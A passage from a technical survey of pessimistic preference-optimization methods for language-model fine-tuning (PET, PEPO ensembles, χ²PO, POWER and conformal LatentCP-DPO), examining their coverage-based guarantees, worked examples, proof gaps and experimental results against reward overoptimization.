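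| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the policy trained on the PET model did as well as the best regularised one. This is good evidence that distance from the reference isn't harmful in itself, but it doesn't show that removing the penalty gives a better policy, since the results of 40.8% and 40.2% are nearly equal. Direct comparisons favoured the PET policy somewhat more. Over two training runs, it beat the regularised PPO policy 57.2% of the time, but it beat DPO only 51.2% of the time, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

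The theory doesn't fully explain why the PET policy kept performing well. Xu and colleagues prove that the best-of-$n$ policy for the PET reward nearly matches any other best-of-$n$ policy that the data cover. But the PET policy, trained with PPO, reached a KL divergence of 114 from the starting model, while best-of-64 selection can reach at most about 3.2, according to a bound that Xiong and colleagues quote. The PET policy's success therefore depends on the lowered scores generalising far beyond the responses that PET sampled.

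The proof also assumes that the PET reward is the least favourable for the final policy. The minimisation only ensures that the reward is least favourable when the policy can adapt to it. The assumption therefore exchanges the maximum and minimum, which was also a problem for e-DPO, and without a KL penalty the best response to a reward may not be unique.

PET can't be used in a DPO-style loss without restoring the KL penalty. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log probability ratio, so at $\beta=0$ it is zero for every policy and there is nothing to train. A developer could use the PET reward model as the target in d-DPO with a positive $\beta$, though Xu and colleagues did not try this. The closest evidence is their PPO run with the KL penalty, where the PET reward did worse than the ordinary one, 36.0% to 40.2%. They tested only one penalty weight, so a smaller $\beta$ might suit a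 reward that is already pessimistic.

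## Ensembles of policies and guarantees that depend on coverage

The theorem behind e-DPO involves no sample size, but several results for other DPO-style methods bound how far a trained policy falls short after $N$ preference pairs. These bounds depend on coverage, or how well the responses in the data represent those a given policy would produce. Barla and colleagues prove such a bound for PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), a method that combines several DPO policies and needs no reward model.

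### Coverage of one policy and of every policy

Let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution that produced the responses in the preference pairs. The single-policy concentrability coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{data}}$, averaged over the policy's own responses. It equals 1 when the policy matches the data and grows as the policy gives more responses that are rare in the data. The all-policy coefficient is the largest value of $C(\pi)$ over all policies.

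One of the test problems in the PEPO paper has three responses, A, B and C, which make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data.

| Policy | $C(\pi)$ |
|---|---|
| Same as the data | 1 |
| Always B | 1.08 |
| One third each | 6.6 |
| Always A | 25 |
| Always C | 33.3 |

The all-policy coefficient is 33.3, because the worst-case policy always gives the rarest response. If we add a fourth response that never occurs in the data, the all-policy coefficient becomes infinite, but the coefficient for "always B" stays at 1.08. With language models, the all-policy coefficient is enormous because almost every possible text has a probability near zero under $\pi_{\text{data}}$.

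The two coefficients matter for different errors. Let $\hat r$ be an estimate of the true reward $r^*$, let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for $\hat r$, and let $J$ be the true reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*-\hat r]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*].$$

The first term is how much the estimate underestimates the reward of $\pi$'s responses, and the second is how much it overestimates the reward of the trained policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, each term is at most $\sqrt{C}\cdot e$, where $C$ is the coefficient of the policy in that term and $e$ is the root-mean-square error of $\hat r$ on the data. Suppose $e = 0.1$. If $\pi$ always answers B, the first term is at most 0.10. If the trained policy always answers C, the second can reach 0.58, because an error of 0.58 on 3% of the data gives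 a root-mean-square error of only 0.1.

Nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce, so a bound for an ordinary method such as DPO has to allow for the worst one and therefore depends on the all-policy coefficient. If $\hat r$ never exceeds $r^*$, the second term drops out, as in the guarantee of Xiong and colleagues, and only the coefficient of $\pi$ remains. Barla and colleagues therefore treat a bound with the single-policy coefficient as a certificate against overoptimization. It guarantees that the trained policy nearly matches any policy that the data cover well, which is of little use if the data cover no good policy.

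The data can also cover a policy well when that policy is far from the reference policy. Suppose the reference in the example gives C a probability of 0.9995 and A and B 0.00025 each. A policy that always answers B then has a reverse KL of 8.3 from the reference, even though 93% of the data are B. Xu and colleagues call the KL penalty over-pessimistic because it excludes such policies.

### Training one policy on each part of the data

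Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO have single-policy guarantees, but these require some knowledge of $\pi_{\text{data}}$, which developers often lack. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. PEPO avoids this problem by estimating uncertainty from disagreement between policies.

The developer splits the preference pairs into $L$ separate subsets of equal size and trains one policy on each, as a low-rank adapter on a shared frozen model. Because no two policies share a pair, the random errors in their labels are independent, as the proof requires. Each policy's implicit reward is one estimate of the true reward.

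The members train with a modified DPO loss. Barla and colleagues want an estimate that lies below the true probability that response $a$ beats $b$, and also below the true probability that $b$ beats $a$. No ordinary Bradley-Terry estimate can do both, since its two probabilities sum to one. They therefore allow a third outcome, a tie:

$$p(a\succ b) = \frac{e^{g/2}}{e^{g/2}+e^{-g/2}+\lambda} = \sigma\big(g-\log(1+\lambda e^{g/2})\big),$$

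where $g$ is the implicit reward gap between $a$ and $b$, and $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how likely ties are. This is the usual sigmoid shifted to the right. At a gap of 2 with $\lambda=1$, the probabilities are 0.67 for $a$, 0.09 for $b$ and 0.24 for a tie, while the ordinary model gives 0.88 and 0.12. Both probabilities of winning have fallen.

However, lower probabilities don't make the policy itself more cautious. The data contain no ties, so minimizing the loss widens the gap to compensate. If 88% of annotators prefer $a$, the optimal gap is 2 under DPO and 3.1 with $\lambda=1$. Barla and colleagues note the connection to margin methods such as SimPO.

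In the theory, $\lambda$ depends on how often the subset contains each pair. If a member sees a pair ten times and $a$ wins seven, the proof requires the member to estimate $a$'s chance as $7/12$ and $b$'s as $3/12$. The first value corresponds to a gap of 0.34 in favour of $a$ and the second to a gap of 1.10. A policy has only one gap for each pair, so it cannot match both, and the proof as printed contains a mistake at this step. It may be possible to repair the proof, because when a pair has many labels, at least roughly one member in four would underestimate $a$'s chance even without this downward shift, and the same is true for $b$. The minimum over many members would therefore still be pessimistic. The shift matters most for pairs with very few labels.

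### Combining the policies

In the May 2026 revision of the paper, the combined policy is

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\;\pi^\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta^\ell(x)},$$

where $\pi^\ell$ is member $\ell$ and $\zeta^\ell(x)$ is its average log probability ratio to the reference, over the responses to prompt $x$ in the other members' subsets. This is the best policy for the response-level minimum of the members' implicit rewards. The factor $e^{-\zeta}$ removes the offset between members. Without it, a member that had moved most of its probability to unrelated text would set the minimum for every response in the data.

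Leaving out the factor for now, suppose two members give responses A, B and C probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The minimums are (0.1, 0.2, 0.1), which sum to 0.4, and dividing by that sum gives a combined policy of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). This policy favours B, the only response to which both members give the same probability, although neither ranks it first.

The sum over all responses cannot be computed for real text, so Barla and colleagues use rejection sampling. The system draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the target, here the minimum, divided by that member's own probability. When it draws from the first member, it accepts A one time in seven and always accepts B and C. It accepts 40% of draws overall, so an answer takes 2.5 draws on average, and ten draws give a 99% chance of at least one acceptance.

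Rejection sampling works only if the proposing member's probability is never below the target. That holds for the plain minimum but can fail once the factor $e^{-\zeta}$ is included, which Barla and colleagues overlook. If the reference and the data both give each response probability one third, each member's $\zeta$ is −0.32 and the factor is 1.38. The target for B becomes 0.28, but the proposing member gives it only 0.2, so the acceptance probability would be 1.38. Capping it at 1 would produce (0.32, 0.46, 0.23) instead of the intended policy. This failure is typical because, when the data responses come from the reference, $\zeta$ is on average $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^\ell)$, which is never positive.

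The system can fix this by dividing by $\pi^k e^{-\zeta^k}$ instead of $\pi^k$ when the proposal comes from member $k$. The minimum includes this quantity, so the ratio never exceeds 1. In the example, the expected number of draws is again 2.5.

### From whole responses to tokens

Long answers make rejection sampling slow, because small disagreements accumulate. If the members' minimums sum to 0.99 at every token, an answer of 500 tokens may need up to 150 draws. For most of their experiments, Barla and colleagues therefore apply the rule at each token:

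$$\pi_{\text{out}}(t\mid \text{text so far})\;\propto\;\min_\ell\,\pi^\ell(t\mid\text{text so far}).$$

The sum now runs over the vocabulary and is quick to compute. The factor $e^{-\zeta}$ no longer appears, but it could not help with a new prompt anyway, because the data contain no responses to that prompt to average over.

The token-level rule can behave quite differently from the original response-level minimum. Suppose answers have two tokens, and both members start with "yes" or "no" with equal probability. After "yes", both members give the two possible second tokens 0.5 each. After "no", one member gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The response-level minimum makes 83% of answers start with "yes", because the members disagree about every answer that starts with "no". The token-level rule makes 50% of answers start with "yes", because the members disagree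 only at the second token.

Barla and colleagues derive the token-level rule as the exact optimum for a reward that sums the worst case at each token. The example contradicts this, because the best policy for that reward also starts with "yes" 83% of the time. They acknowledge that they have no bound on the estimation error of the token-level version, so their theorem doesn't cover the method in their main experiments.

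Distillation, which they did not test, is another way to avoid slow sampling. Like the other response-level scores, the minimum of the members' corrected implicit rewards can replace $r$ in the d-DPO loss. In the example with A, B and C, a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$, the score of B exceeds those of A and C by $\log 2$, and distillation would train a single policy to give the three responses probabilities (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Generation would then take the same compute as with plain DPO. The $\zeta$ correction could also be used, at least for prompts in the data.

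### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers a finite set of prompts $\mathcal X$ and a finite set of responses $\mathcal A$, with a separate parameter for each combination. Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with true rewards between 0 and $R$, and both responses in each pair come independently from $\pi_{\text{data}}$. If a pair occurs several times, the subsets share the copies evenly. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, PEPO satisfies for every policy $\pi$

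$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{out}})\;\le\;\tilde O\left(\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,K}{N}},\;\frac{C_\infty(\pi)\,K}{\beta N}\right\}\right),\qquad K=e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\log\tfrac1\delta,$$

where $C_\infty(\pi)$ is the largest ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{data}}$ for any response, and $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors and powers of $R$. The first bound halves when the data quadruple, and the second halves when they double, but the second is smaller only with a lot of data or a large $\beta$. The factor $e^R$ reflects how little a comparison reveals when one response is far better, since the annotator's choice is then nearly certain.

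The theorem uses $L = \lceil 3.5\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)\rceil$ members. Each member independently has about a one in four chance of underestimating a given win probability, so all $L$ fail to do so with probability at most $e^{-2L/7}$, and $L$ has to be large enough for the guarantee to cover every pair of responses. Adding more members only weakens the guarantee, because each member trains on fewer pairs and the bound on the squared estimation error grows with $L^2$. The best size is therefore the smallest one that ensures pessimism.

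In practice, far fewer members suffice. For one prompt with 20 responses and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 32 members. In a simulation of that size, Barla and colleagues found that ensembles of every size they tried identified the best response on all five seeds, and that three members did best.

The bound is uninformative for language models. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 prompts with one pair each. Even if each prompt had only the four possible responses collected for the dataset, $|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/N$ would be 16, and the bound would exceed the largest possible difference in reward. Each prompt also falls into only one subset, so the other members are not trained on it. Their disagreement about it comes from how they generalise, which the theorem does not cover. Barla and colleagues suggest that their good experimental results may mean the finite setting is accurate enough,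 but the results could equally have other causes.

The theorem also concerns only random errors in labels. Like the ensembles of reward models, PEPO would learn any bias that the annotators share.

### Experiments with 7B to 34B models

Barla and colleagues trained adapters on Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Yi-34B, using UltraFeedback preference data and $\beta=0.1$. They measured how often a Llama 3 70B judge preferred a policy's answers to those of its starting model on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

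DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not help, because higher validation losses coincided with higher win rates. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off with ensembles of at least three members for Llama and two for the 7B models. Larger ensembles did worse on Zephyr and Mistral, in line with the theory. Barla and colleagues show the results for plain DPO and Yi-34B only in plots, but give exact win rates against two other pessimistic methods, each at its best epoch.

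| Starting model | PEPO, token-level | χ²PO | DPO with fine-tuning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead over χ²PO is about 2.5 standard errors for each model. These errors reflect only the choice of prompts. Barla and colleagues trained with one random seed and seem to have picked the best epochs using the same win rates they report.

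Part of PEPO's stability may come from slower training. With 61,000 pairs and batches of 64, DPO takes about 950 steps per epoch, while each of three PEPO members takes about 320. After six epochs, a PEPO member has taken about as many steps as DPO has after two. Plotting win rates against steps, or against distance from the reference policy, would show whether the worst-case rule adds anything beyond the effect of slower training.

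The exact size of the shift in the loss seems to matter little. Barla and colleagues used a constant of 0.1 instead of the count-based values from the theory, and other values in a similar range made no substantial difference.

#### The cost of generating answers

Training PEPO takes about as much total compute as DPO, since each member processes only its share of the data. With four members on four GPUs, an epoch for the Llama model took 0.9 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for a single model on one GPU. PEPO is slower at generation because every member has to score every token.

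Answering and scoring the 805 prompts on one A100 GPU took about 1.25 hours with the token-level rule and about 80 hours with rejection sampling using the exact minimum. Rejection sampling had a win rate of 67.8% on Llama early in training, but as the ensemble members diverged, its acceptance rate fell towards zero and the sampler kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts per answer. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could use such failures as a sign that it should answer "I do not know".

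They also tried a milder rule that replaces the minimum with the mean of the members' probabilities minus $\eta$ times their standard deviation. At $\eta=\sqrt{L-1}$ this value is never above the minimum, and with two members it equals the minimum. In practice they used $\eta=0.1$, which gave an acceptance rate of about 0.8 and a run time of about four hours. On Llama after one epoch, it also gave the best win rate of any sampling rule.

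At that setting the rule is barely pessimistic. The standard deviation of $L$ non-negative numbers is at most $\sqrt{L-1}$ times their mean, so with three members the rule lowers a response's average probability by at most 14%, even if only one member gives the response a high probability. On the earlier example it gives (0.39, 0.21, 0.39), while the plain average gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and the minimum gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). If a rule this close to averaging does best, the gain over DPO may come mostly from averaging several policies. A result for the plain average would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report one.

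### Guarantees that need to know where the data came from

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) proposed χ²-regularised preference optimization (χ²PO), which changes the penalty for leaving the reference. It replaces the log probability ratio $\log z$ in the DPO loss, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with $z+\log z$, and clips the resulting gap at $2R$. The added term corresponds to a χ² penalty, $\sum_y \pi^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1$. If the data come from the reference, this is the concentrability coefficient minus 1, so the method directly penalises poor coverage. A KL penalty is much weaker. In the three-response example, with the reference equal to the data, always answering C has a χ² divergence of 32 but a reverse KL of only 3.5.

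If the data come from a source other than the reference policy, χ²PO penalises the wrong policies. When the reference gives B a probability of 0.00025, a policy that always answers B has a χ² divergence of about 4,000 from it, even though the data cover B very well. In Barla and colleagues' simulation of this case, χ²PO treated B's high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse response. DPO also failed, while PEPO found the best response once it had enough data. When they set the reference equal to the data distribution, χ²PO and PEPO both beat DPO.

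Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, tested the same issue at a larger scale, with 8-billion-parameter policies. Two settings used preference data from existing datasets, and in the other two the starting model generated the responses and a reward model ranked them. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Preference data | Starting model | DPO | DPO with fine-tuning term | χ²PO |
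|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing HelpSteer2 pairs | 8.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 11.1 |
| Existing UltraFeedback pairs | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 13.2 |
| Own responses, HelpSteer2 prompts | 33.4 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 42.1 |
| Own responses, UltraFeedback prompts | 33.4 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 44.3 |

χ²PO trails DPO by 7 to 9 points on existing data and matches or slightly beats it on the model's own responses, as its theory would suggest. The two pairs of settings also have different starting models, so the origin of the data may not be the whole explanation. The results also weaken the comparison with PEPO. On UltraFeedback pairs, Barla and colleagues found χ²PO ahead of DPO with a fine-tuning term, and Rashidinejad and Tian found the reverse. A baseline's rank can evidently depend on the tuning and the judge.

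The fine-tuning term is the imitation loss from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, which pulls the policy towards a baseline policy's responses. Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires data that cover the baseline well and a convex class of rewards. Barla and colleagues object that the method requires knowledge of $\pi_{\text{data}}$. That seems too strong, because the loss needs only samples from the baseline, not their probabilities. Liu and colleagues suggest using the preferred responses, which every preference dataset contains, as the baseline.

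Barla and colleagues translate these guarantees into their finite setting. The table shows how many pairs each method needs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| PEPO | $C\,e^{R}\,\lvert\mathcal X\rvert\,\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| χ²PO, with $C$ known | $C\,e^{4R}\,\lvert\mathcal X\rvert\,\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
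| χ²PO, with $C$ unknown | $C^2 e^{4R}\,\lvert\mathcal X\rvert\,\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | $C^4 e^{4R}\,\lvert\mathcal X\rvert\,\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |

The published requirement for χ²PO contains $e^{2R}$, but solving the published bound for the number of pairs gives $e^{4R}$. Of the four requirements, PEPO's depends least on coverage and most on the number of responses. With $C=10$ and $R=1$, PEPO's requirement is lower than that of χ²PO with unknown $C$ only if each prompt has fewer than about 200 possible responses. This comparison is rough because all four requirements are upper bounds with different hidden constants. The guarantees for χ²PO and for the fine-tuning term also extend to general classes of models, while PEPO's covers only finite tables. Barla and colleagues say the most important open problem is to find a method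 that has both this generality and PEPO's weaker dependence on coverage.

### Robust rewards and the single bad label

*P3O* (Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization) applies pessimism to reinforcement learning from a fixed set of preferences. It trains a reward or preference function on pairs of responses collected with a base policy, then optimizes objectives that account for that function's uncertainty. The paper claims provable robustness to overoptimization and reports strong resilience when fine-tuning language models. Unlike the DPO-style methods, the method needs the learned function throughout policy training.

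Rashidinejad and Tian keep the single supervised loss but drop the KL penalty, because they prove that staying close to the reference isn't pessimistic enough. They consider three responses with rewards between 0 and 1, where the data cover the best response well and a poor response hardly at all. For any amount of data, there is at least a 9.9% chance that DPO, IPO, SimPO and χ²PO all end up more than 0.15 below the best policy in the class, even though that policy is close to the reference.

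The theorem relies on a single wrong label. If C's reward is 1 lower than A's, annotators still prefer C 27% of the time. If each pair includes C with probability $1/N$, the probability that exactly one of $N$ pairs includes C is at least $1/e\approx 37\%$. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the theorem's 9.9%. Nothing else in the data compares C with A, so minimizing the loss raises C above A as far as possible. The result doesn't contradict the guarantee for χ²PO, which assumes that the data come from the starting model.

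Their method, POWER, starts from almost the same max-min problem as Liu and colleagues but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy, $-\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, which rewards policies for spreading out their probability. With weights of $w(y) = 1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\tfrac{\log\pi(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\tfrac{\log\pi(y_l)}{|y_l|}+\tfrac1{|y_w|}-\tfrac1{|y_l|}\Big]\Big)-\eta\beta\,\tfrac{\log\pi(y_w)}{|y_w|}.$$

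The last term protects against the bad label by raising the probability of responses in proportion to how often they appear as winners, and A appears far more often than C. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER finds the best policy in their example whenever $\eta > (2+e)/(N-2-e)$, a threshold of about 0.05 for 100 pairs.

POWER's guarantee for general reward classes also depends only on the coverage of the policy it competes with. The shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ and, because there is no KL penalty, doesn't grow with that policy's distance from the reference. The entropy adds to the bound the logarithm of the product of the maximum response length and the vocabulary size, which is about 17 for 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000. With equal weights, this term would grow in proportion to the maximum length and reach about 10,000 in the same example.

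A guarantee that depends on coverage does not ensure that the trained policy is at least as good as the starting model. For example, the starting model may already favour the best response, while the data contain that response in only one pair, where the annotator happened to reject it. The starting model then has a large concentrability coefficient, so the bound allows the trained policy to be much worse. Rashidinejad and Tian construct such a case, in which DPO, χ²PO and DPO with a fine-tuning term all lose more than 0.1 with probability at least 9.9%. POWER loses more than 0.2 in the same example.

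Their remedy is to let the labels change during training. After each step, a pair's label moves part of the way towards the value at which its gradient would be zero. Rare pairs change the policy slowly, so their labels adapt before the policy has moved far, and the policy's preference on those pairs stays near the starting model's. Common pairs still move the policy to the preference in the data. On AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, another benchmark of answer quality, POWER with these dynamic labels beat DPO by up to 13.0 and 11.5 points, respectively. The developer has to choose how fast the labels change, which determines how much the policy relies on the data and how much on the starting model, as with $\gamma$ in dp-DPO.

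## Reward sets with a stated probability of containing the truth

A developer who trains an ensemble of reward models doesn't know how likely the ensemble is to contain the true reward. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that attaches error rates to predictions, can provide an estimate. In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use it to build a set of plausible reward gaps for each pair of responses, then train the policy against the worst case in that set. A different group wrote *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*.

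### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a developer wants a model to predict, for each new example, a set of labels that contains the correct one at least 90% of the time. The developer sets aside labelled examples that the model has not trained on, called calibration examples. Each gets a nonconformity score, which is high when the true label fits the model's prediction poorly. A common choice is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the true label.

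With 19 calibration examples, the developer takes the 18th smallest score as a threshold. The prediction set for a new example contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 19, its true label's score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The score is therefore among the 18 smallest, and the true label in the set, with probability 18/20, or 90%.

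With $n$ calibration examples and an error rate of $\gamma$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\gamma)\rceil$-th smallest score. With 19 examples and $\gamma = 0.04$, that would be the 20th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every label.

This argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. A poor model still gets the promised coverage, but its sets are large and uninformative. Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

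### From labels to a set of reward gaps

Liu and colleagues can observe annotators' choices but not the rewards behind them, so they need an extra step to get from a set of labels to a set of rewards. They start by splitting the labelled pairs into two parts, one for training and one for calibration. Ordinary DPO on the training part gives a pilot policy, whose implicit reward gaps predict which response annotators will choose.

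Suppose there are 19 calibration pairs, $\gamma = 0.1$, and the threshold score corresponds to a pilot probability of 0.3. The prediction set for a new pair contains each outcome that the pilot gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the pilot gives the two responses win probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the set contains only a win for the first response. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the set contains both outcomes.

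A reward gap is compatible with this set if annotators with that gap would produce a label in the set with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = \gamma/\alpha$, $\gamma$ is the error rate for labels, and $\alpha$ is the error rate for reward gaps. These error rates are unrelated to the penalty weights written with the same letters in dp-DPO and p-DPO.

When the set contains both outcomes, every gap is compatible. When it contains only a win for the first response, the Bradley-Terry model requires $\sigma(\text{gap}) \ge 1-\varepsilon$, which means

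$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the compatible gaps are those of at least $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If the pilot gives neither outcome enough probability, the set is empty, and Liu and colleagues then allow every gap.

### The worst case for one pair

The final policy trains on new, unlabelled pairs. For each pair, an adversary picks the compatible gap under which the policy's predictions of the annotators' choices are worst. In the max-min objective of Fisch and colleagues, the adversary instead minimises the policy's gain in reward.

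Let $g$ be the policy's implicit gap and $q$ the probability that annotators choose the first response. The policy's expected log-likelihood is

$$q\log\sigma(g)+(1-q)\log\sigma(-g) = \log\sigma(-g)+q\,g,$$

because $\log\sigma(g)-\log\sigma(-g)=g$. This is a straight line in $q$, so the worst case is always at one end of the allowed range.

If the set contains only a win for the first response, $q$ lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and 1. For a positive $g$ the adversary chooses $q = 1-\varepsilon$, and for a negative $g$ it chooses $q = 1$. If the set contains both outcomes, $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the adversary makes annotators always choose the response that the policy ranks lower. The resulting losses are

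$$\mathcal L_{\text{one}} = -\log\sigma(g)+\varepsilon\max(g,0), \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{both}} = -\log\sigma(-|g|),$$

which match the closed form that Liu and colleagues give, apart from the sign. The table shows them for $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

| Implicit gap | DPO loss | One outcome in the set | Both outcomes in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
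| 1 | 0.313 | 0.513 | 1.313 |
| 1.39 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 1.609 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.649 | 3.049 |

With one outcome and positive $g$, the loss is label smoothing with a label of 80%. Its slope is $\varepsilon-\sigma(-g)$, which is zero when $g = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 1.39 here. When $g$ is negative, the loss is that of DPO. With both outcomes, the best gap is 0, so the policy keeps the reference's ratio between the two responses. In either case, the best gap is the compatible one closest to zero, as the forward KL penalty in p-DPO selects the smallest plausible gap.

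If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 or more, a gap of zero is compatible with every set. The best gap is then zero for every pair, so the policy learns nothing from the comparisons.

The pilot policy determines which response should win each unlabelled pair, and the calibration labels only set the threshold. For pairs, the method is therefore close to self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident predictions. It also gives every confident pair the same target, so in the example, pilot probabilities of 0.71 and 0.99 both lead to a gap of 1.39. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it does not determine the pair's total probability, and plain distillation has the same limitation.

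### What the coverage theorem promises

Liu and colleagues prove that the compatible set contains the true reward gap with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the pairs are exchangeable and annotators follow the assumed preference model. Let $R$ be the probability that annotators produce a label outside the prediction set for a given pair. The conformal guarantee bounds the average of $R$ by $\gamma$, so by Markov's inequality $R$ exceeds $\gamma/\alpha$ for at most a fraction $\alpha$ of pairs. The true gap is in the compatible set whenever $R$ is at most $\gamma/\alpha$.

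The next table lists the settings for several of the experiments. Nectar is a dataset of ranked chat responses, so its last entry shows what the same setting would mean for pairs.

| Experiment | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | $\varepsilon$ | Promised coverage | Best gap, one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 20% of labels flipped | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% | 1.39 |
| HelpSteer2, original labels | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 70% | 1.87 |
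| Synthetic pairs | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 70% | 0.69 |
| Nectar | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 70% | 0 |

The guaranteed coverage is marginal, meaning it is an average over pairs and calibration samples. A label set with 90% coverage could cover 95% of labels on nine-tenths of the prompts and only 45% on the remaining tenth, which might be the medical questions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input under an arbitrary continuous distribution.

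The average can also hide misses on the pairs that matter for training. A set that allows every gap always contains the truth, so all misses fall on the other pairs. If two-thirds of the pairs had both outcomes in their sets, a 30% error rate would allow the truth to lie outside the set for 90% of the pairs that give the policy a direction. In practice the sets seem much more cautious than the theorem requires. In a test with real Nectar prompts and invented rewards, the sets contained the true rewards 97.5% of the time, compared with a guaranteed coverage of 70%.

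Averaging over calibration samples matters mainly when the samples are small. With continuous scores, the error rate for one calibration sample follows a known beta distribution. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the standard deviation of that error rate is 6.5 percentage points for 19 pairs and 1.3 for 500. On HelpSteer2, with 500 calibration pairs and a requested coverage of 90%, label coverage was 89.0% for LatentCP-DPO and 88.25% for DPO. Both are within the expected variation.

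The guarantee also applies only to responses like those in the calibration pairs. A trained policy may produce quite different responses, and overoptimization arises from these.

### When the premises fail

Exchangeability fails if the unlabelled prompts come from a different source than the calibration prompts, or if annotators' standards have changed in the meantime. The other premise, a correct preference model, has an explicit price in the theorem. If $\Delta$ is the average distance between the true label probabilities and those of the model (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the chance of missing the true reward is at most

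$$\alpha\Big(1+\frac{\Delta}{\gamma}\Big).$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.04$, a distance of 0.04 raises this limit from 30% to 60%, and a distance of 0.1 makes the guarantee empty. At $\gamma = 0.2$, a distance of 0.1 raises it only to 45%. The settings that keep the most information about preference strength are therefore the most sensitive to model errors.

The Bradley-Terry model can represent any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1 for a single pair, so it fails only when one reward function has to fit several pairs. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, each comparison implies a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of its winner. No reward function can produce all three gaps, because the gaps around a cycle must sum to zero.

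Liu and colleagues tested mild violations by swapping neighbouring responses in 10% of rankings, or by making annotators up to 10% more random in their later choices. The loss of the trained policy rose by 7.5% and 5.4% respectively. Coverage of the rewards stayed at about 98%, partly because the prediction sets grew by about 9%. Both violations are random errors. A consistent preference for long answers would not violate either premise, because it would be part of the reward that the labels reflect, and the sets would cover this biased reward with the stated probability.

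### Bounds on the policy's loss

Let $J$ again be the true reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy. For pairs, Liu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{C_1C_2}{2\beta}\left(\mathcal E+\Psi+\frac{d+\log(2/\delta)}{n_{\text{opt}}}\right),$$

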